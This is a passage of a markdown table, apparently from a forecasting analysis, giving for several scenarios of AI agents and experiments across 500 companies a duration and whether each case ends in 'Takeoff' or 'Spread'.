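| Agents for 500 companies, *d* = 5 | 1.6 years | Takeoff | Takeoff | Spread | Spread |
| Agents for 500 companies, *d* = 3.2 | 2.2 years | Takeoff | Takeoff | Takeoff | Spread |
| Agents and small experiments for 500, *d* = 5 | 2.8 years | Takeoff | Takeoff | Takeoff | Spread |
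| Agents and large experiments for 500, *d* = 5 | 7.7 years | Takeoff | Takeoff | Takeoff | Takeoff |
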